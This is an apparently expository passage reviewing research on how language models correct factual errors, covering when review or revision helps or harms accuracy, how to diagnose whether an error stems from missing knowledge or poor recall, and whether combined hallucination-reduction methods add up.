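Seeing a wrong answer can also mislead a reviewer that would have been right alone. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 783 of 1,000 mathematics questions by itself, 788 after reviewing its own answers, and 743 after reviewing answers from another model, Ministral-8B. Qwen had solved 254 questions that Ministral got wrong, but after seeing Ministral's answers it got only 157 of them right. A reviewer should therefore answer the question before it sees the draft.

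*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found that correction works well with reliable outside feedback. It can also work after large-scale fine-tuning for correction, or on tasks that are unusually easy to check. Code is well suited to outside feedback because a program can run it and return the error message.

Feedback helps only if it is right or the model can tell when it is wrong. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) suggested a wrong answer when a model had answered correctly and the right answer when it had not, without giving evidence in either case.

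| Model | Right answers dropped after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

The last model accepted every suggested correction, good or bad, so its output was only as accurate as the suggestions. A misleading web page could therefore make a corrector's answer worse by as much as a good page improves it. These models are small or older, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

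### Whether reasoning models change this

Reasoning models had almost none of the weakness that Tsui found, apparently because of their training. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two sets of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. After he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such traces, the gap between how well the model corrected a user's errors and how well it corrected its own shrank by 76%.

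A reasoning model may already correct many slips before it gives its answer, leaving fewer for a later review to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's related finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose remaining errors are deeper.

Recent models still make many harmful changes when asked to reconsider difficult judgments. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, choose between two research plans in 248 cases. One plan came from an AI agent and the other from a senior researcher who had corrected it. The models then reviewed their choices twice without feedback.

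| | Errors repaired | Errors added | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

The first review raised accuracy only because the models had more wrong choices than right ones to change. The counts imply that they changed 28% of their wrong choices and 31% of their right ones. In the second review, they changed 19% of the wrong choices and 28% of the right ones. The test is harsher than ordinary use because Sun and colleagues selected cases on which the models' answers varied, and it measures research judgment rather than recall of facts.

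A model can also spot a flaw and still respond to it wrongly. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models recommendations from simulators with a built-in fault that made only some of the recommendations wrong. Models that identified the fault still often made the wrong choice, and even the strongest sometimes abandoned a valid recommendation. A review restored some valid choices but introduced new errors in several models. The equivalent mistake with factual claims would be to reject a correct figure because its source is unreliable.

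Reasoning training thus makes a model better at catching slips, but errors that come from missing knowledge still need outside evidence.

### When correction makes an answer worse

A corrector has more chances to do harm when the text is already accurate. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here *a* is the accuracy before correction, *r* is the share of wrong answers that the corrector fixes, and *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Correction therefore lowers accuracy whenever *a* is above r/(r + h).

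In one of Zhang's results, Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, correcting 35% of its wrong answers and making 5.4% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, repeated revision moves accuracy toward 86.5%. The model had started at 89.3%, so revision made more answers wrong (159) than it corrected (122). In school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because it had so many errors to correct. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of models and tests.

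The corrector in the 1,000-claim example repairs 60% of false claims and spoils 5% of true ones, so it improves accuracy only when the share of true claims it receives is below a limit of 92.3%. Correcting every claim would do more harm than good because 95% of the claims in the text are true. The detector prevents this by selecting a set of claims of which only 70% are true. The table shows the results of using the same detector and corrector on texts with different numbers of errors.

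| False claims per 1,000 at the start | After correcting only the flagged claims | After correcting every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 159.5 | 155.0 |
| 50 | 30.8 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 53.5 |

With 300 false claims, correcting every claim works slightly better than correcting only those the detector flags, but with ten, even correcting only the flagged claims adds more errors than it removes. A corrector that works well today could therefore start adding more errors than it removes when the developer switches to a more accurate model.

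The wording of the instructions affects how often a corrector makes true claims false. In Zhang's tests on 11 models, prompts that pushed the model to change its answer increased harmful changes more than helpful ones, and a neutral prompt did the least harm. A developer can also train a small program to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B, always revising lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the program raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on questions about causes, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the program produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. To find out which policy is better, a developer can run the corrector on a few hundred claims already known to be true or false and count the helpful and harmful changes.

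## Finding the cause of an error and combining methods

To choose a method that targets the cause of an error, a developer first has to find that cause, and a single wrong answer doesn't reveal it. If a model gives the heating value of coal coke as 28.0 instead of 24.8, the developer has to change one thing at a time and see how the answers change to find out why.

### Five tests on one wrong answer

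Suppose that the developer has access to the model's training data and gets these invented results.

| Test | Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question 20 times | 28.0 14 times, 24.8 three times, other figures three times | Random variation is not the main cause, since a vote would return 28.0 | 28.0 may be a learned falsehood or just the model's favourite guess |
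| Ask in ten other wordings, 20 times each | 24.8 in 30 of 200 answers | The wording is not the problem | All ten wordings may share the same fault |
| Supply a table that gives 24.8 | 24.8 all 20 times | The knowledge was missing | The table would also correct a learned falsehood or a badly recalled fact |
| Offer credit for abstaining | "I don't know" 13 times out of 20 | The model was guessing | The prompt may make it abstain on everything |
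| Search the training data | Four pages give 28.0, and two give 24.8 | The data were faulty | The model may have learned little from those pages |

In the second test, the original wording produced the right answer, 24.8, as often as the new wordings did, 15% of the time. A few right answers from new wordings therefore don't show that the model only needs a better prompt. At that rate, a model that answers once for each of ten wordings has an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of being right at least once, so the developer has to compare new wordings with repeats of the old one.

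The document test is the least useful for finding the cause, because a good document corrects nearly every kind of error. A more informative version supplies only the part of the page before the figure. This text doesn't contain the answer, but it resembles what the model would have processed in pretraining. If the model now continues with 24.8 in 12 of 20 answers, instead of three, it probably has the figure in its parameters but rarely retrieves it when asked the ordinary question.

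To interpret the abstentions, the developer can offer the same credit for abstaining on questions the model always gets right. If the model still answers those questions, its abstentions on coke reflect real doubt. To prove that the four faulty pages caused the error, the developer would have to retrain the model without them. Outsiders can't even search the training data of most commercial models.

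Most likely, the model learned both figures, recalls the wrong one more easily, and answers despite low confidence because training rewarded guessing. The error would then have three causes, which fits the view of Lamba and colleagues that causes from different stages can compound each other. The tests still help in choosing a remedy. Voting would make this error more consistent, while retrieval would correct it and credit for abstaining would often prevent it. But the tests took 280 answers, not counting the controls, so it makes more sense to diagnose a sample of errors than every one.

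### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Researchers have mostly tried to separate errors where the model never learned the fact from errors where it did. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put each question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If all six answers were wrong, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, they asked again with different text before the question, such as an instruction to be truthful, a story about two students, or three other questions with wrong answers. The models then got 4% to 24% of these known questions wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

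The team then added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but only 1% to 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. The difference is partly due to how the team selected the questions. If a model is right six times out of six and then wrong after one particular opening, almost any further change may bring back the right answer.

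Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *HACK* that the two kinds of error respond differently. They edited the models' activations, leaving the prompt unchanged, and corrected 13% to 21% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, compared with 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. Most errors of both kinds remained.

Models are also confident in some of the errors they make despite knowing the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), 10% to 40% of such errors scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain missed many of these confident errors, and repeated sampling missed the most. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer may therefore still know the right one.

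Kim and colleagues used a looser test of knowledge to separate correctable errors from persistent ones. They counted an error as correctable if the model gave even one right answer under any wording, instruction or decoding setting. Methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the correctable errors they detected, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the persistent errors, but they also worked better on correctable ones. The model answered the typical correctable question correctly in only 13% to 17% of rewordings, so some of the right answers may have been luck. The number of persistent errors is also only an upper limit on the number caused by missing knowledge, since another wording might have worked.

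The test with an incomplete page comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who applied it to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. A fact counted as stored if a model could complete the original passage, or answer a question placed after it, more than half the time. It counted as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse. (One direct question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse asks which band first played there.)

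GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning can therefore be a good remedy for poor recall even when a question needs no calculation.

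Poor recall also affected rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Many of the leading models' errors on rare Wikipedia facts therefore probably come from poor recall rather than missing knowledge. This may not be true of facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in training.

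The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact but all four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). Real results are not independent, so the distortion is smaller. A gap remains even on direct questions alone, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

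The way researchers define knowledge greatly affects how many errors they attribute to ignorance.

| Study | Condition for having the knowledge | Errors despite knowledge, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Right six times out of six | About 10% on one question set and 5% on another |
| Kim and colleagues, two small models | Right at least once under any variation | 62% |
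| Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Passes either storage test | More than 70% |

The first row's percentages are derived from the published rates under realistic prompts and exclude the few questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had failed to store fell as model size increased, from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

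Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. Their findings don't necessarily contradict the rewording results, because the tests compared whole distributions of scores, and rewording can change individual answers even if no wording scores better overall.

A hint can also reveal stored knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. The hint gives away part of the answer, but the models could solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning without it. The hint corrected about two thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. The method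 can test for stored knowledge but is not yet a way to fix errors. Trying different first characters without knowing the answer gained little, because the models usually chose their own wrong beginning.

### A bank's document extraction system

Pesaranghader and Li describe a bank system that extracts names, dates and amounts from loan applications, contracts and statements. Each of their three groups of causes has a tier with its own warning signs and remedies.

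| Tier | Warning signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Low confidence, high entropy or disagreement between samples | Adjusting confidence, or keeping only answers on which samples agree |
| Context | A field that doesn't fit its description, or inconsistent reasoning | Rewriting the prompt or summarising a long document |
| Data | A value that conflicts with other sources or a database | Retrieval, or fine-tuning on verified examples |

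After applying a remedy, the system checks the answer again. If the error remains, the system passes it to another tier or a person. Repeated errors in one tier can also be a reason to change another. For example, if many extracted values fail the database check, the prompt may be unclear about which value to extract.

The warning signs don't always identify the right tier. Elsewhere in the paper, a model gives a loan agreement's effective date as 1 January 2024 when the document says 15 March 2024. Samples might differ on this date because the prompt doesn't specify which date to extract, and that variation would send a context problem to the model tier. Sending unresolved errors to another tier helps in such cases, but the first remedy is wasted.

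The case study lists fewer hallucinations, more accurate fields, easier diagnosis and continuous improvement as benefits, but gives no error rates or document counts to support them. It also doesn't compare the full system with a single tier or with no tiers. The most useful addition would be a comparison between choosing a remedy by diagnosis and applying one good remedy to every error. If using retrieval for every document worked just as well, the bank would have little reason to diagnose errors.

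### Whether the gains add up

The gains from combining several methods may not simply add up, because two methods may fix the same errors, or one may work only with the help of another. The gains would add up if every error had one cause and each method removed the errors from a different cause.

Fine-tuning on medical knowledge and retrieving it both supply the same missing facts, so their benefits should overlap. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* tested both methods on advice after surgery. The average hallucination score was 2.3 for the original model, 1.3 with fine-tuning, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. If the gains had added up, the combined score would have been 0.4. The three improved systems did not differ significantly from one another. If the lowest possible score was 1, combining the methods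 also had little room to improve on either one alone.

Retrieval can also eliminate the errors that later checks are meant to catch. In *BIOGEN*, a system that interprets gene activity related to antibiotic resistance, retrieval cut the rate of unverifiable identifiers from 0.10 to zero. Adding a group of critic models could not lower that rate further, but it improved the support for individual claims.

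*InEx* (2025) is more informative because it tests every combination of three components: the model's introspection, a check of the text, and a check of the image. The system helps a model answer questions about images. POPE tests whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture, and MMBench tests image understanding more broadly.

| Components | POPE score | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|
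| None | 79.8 | 62.8 |
| Introspection only | 86.4 (+6.6) | 64.0 (+1.2) |
| Text check only | 83.2 (+3.4) | 63.1 (+0.3) |
| Image check only | 85.2 (+5.4) | 63.7 (+0.9) |
| All three | 88.7 (+8.9) | 67.2 (+4.4) |
| Sum of the separate gains | +15.3 | +2.4 |

Combining the three components gave little more than half the sum of their separate gains on POPE, but almost twice the sum on MMBench. The same components can therefore overlap on one task and reinforce each other on another.

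Many studies only remove one component at a time from a finished system, which does not measure the same thing as testing the component alone. On POPE, the text check added 3.4 points when used alone, but removing it from the full system lowered the score by only 1.0. For introspection, the figures were 6.6 and 1.8. *OmniHallu* (2026) detects hallucinations in text, images, video and audio. On image descriptions, removing the step that splits answers into claims lowered its F1 by 7.9 points, and removing the vote among several judges lowered it by 5.3. These figures do not show how well either component would work alone, and their sum does not predict the loss from removing both.

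A component may also do little without another. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, reports that contrasting competing answers did not produce the system's gains without a full recheck against the evidence. The paper also compares its system with a majority vote over repeated checks, because calling the model more often might improve results by itself.

Adding more components can even be a disadvantage. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models on examples of checking their own answers, and extra checking strategies seemed to make those examples more redundant and noisy.

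### Why percentage reductions cannot be multiplied

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, and permission to abstain removed almost 90% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on PopQA. These results can't be multiplied to estimate the effect of using both methods together, because they come from different models and tasks, and the first is based on claims with citations while the second is based on short answers.

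Multiplication would be unreliable even if all of these matched. It assumes that the second method removes the same share of the errors the first leaves behind as it would of all errors. If one method removes a share *a* of the errors and the other a share *b*, and neither interferes with the other, the share left can be anywhere in this range:

max(0, 1 − a − b) ≤ share left ≤ 1 − max(a, b)

If two methods reduce errors by 50% and 90% on their own, combining them should leave 0% to 10% of the original errors. The figure is 10% if abstention already removes every error that search would fix, which is plausible because both act on questions the model can't answer from memory. If the methods interfere with each other, the result can fall outside this range.

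On POPE, the system without any components had an error rate of 20.2%, measured as the distance from a perfect score of 100. Used separately, the three components reduced this rate by 33%, 17% and 27%. If each had the same proportional effect when combined with the others, the error rate with all three would be 8.3%, but it was 11.3%.

Percentage changes also depend on the starting point. In tests of *HalluciGuard-eye*, a system for interpreting eye images, the hallucination rate was 22.2 with a knowledge graph (a structured store of medical facts) and 29.8 without it. The paper reports this 7.6-point difference as a 34.2% increase when the graph is missing, but it is also a 25.5% reduction when the graph is added.

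How much a method reduces errors also depends on the mix of causes in the test. Suppose retrieval fixes 80% of the errors that come from missing knowledge and no others. It will cut total errors by 64% on a test where missing knowledge causes 80% of them, but by 16% where it causes 20%. A developer who wants to know the joint effect of several methods has to measure the combinations on the questions that users will ask. Three methods have eight possible combinations, including using none, and five methods, one for each cause, have 32.
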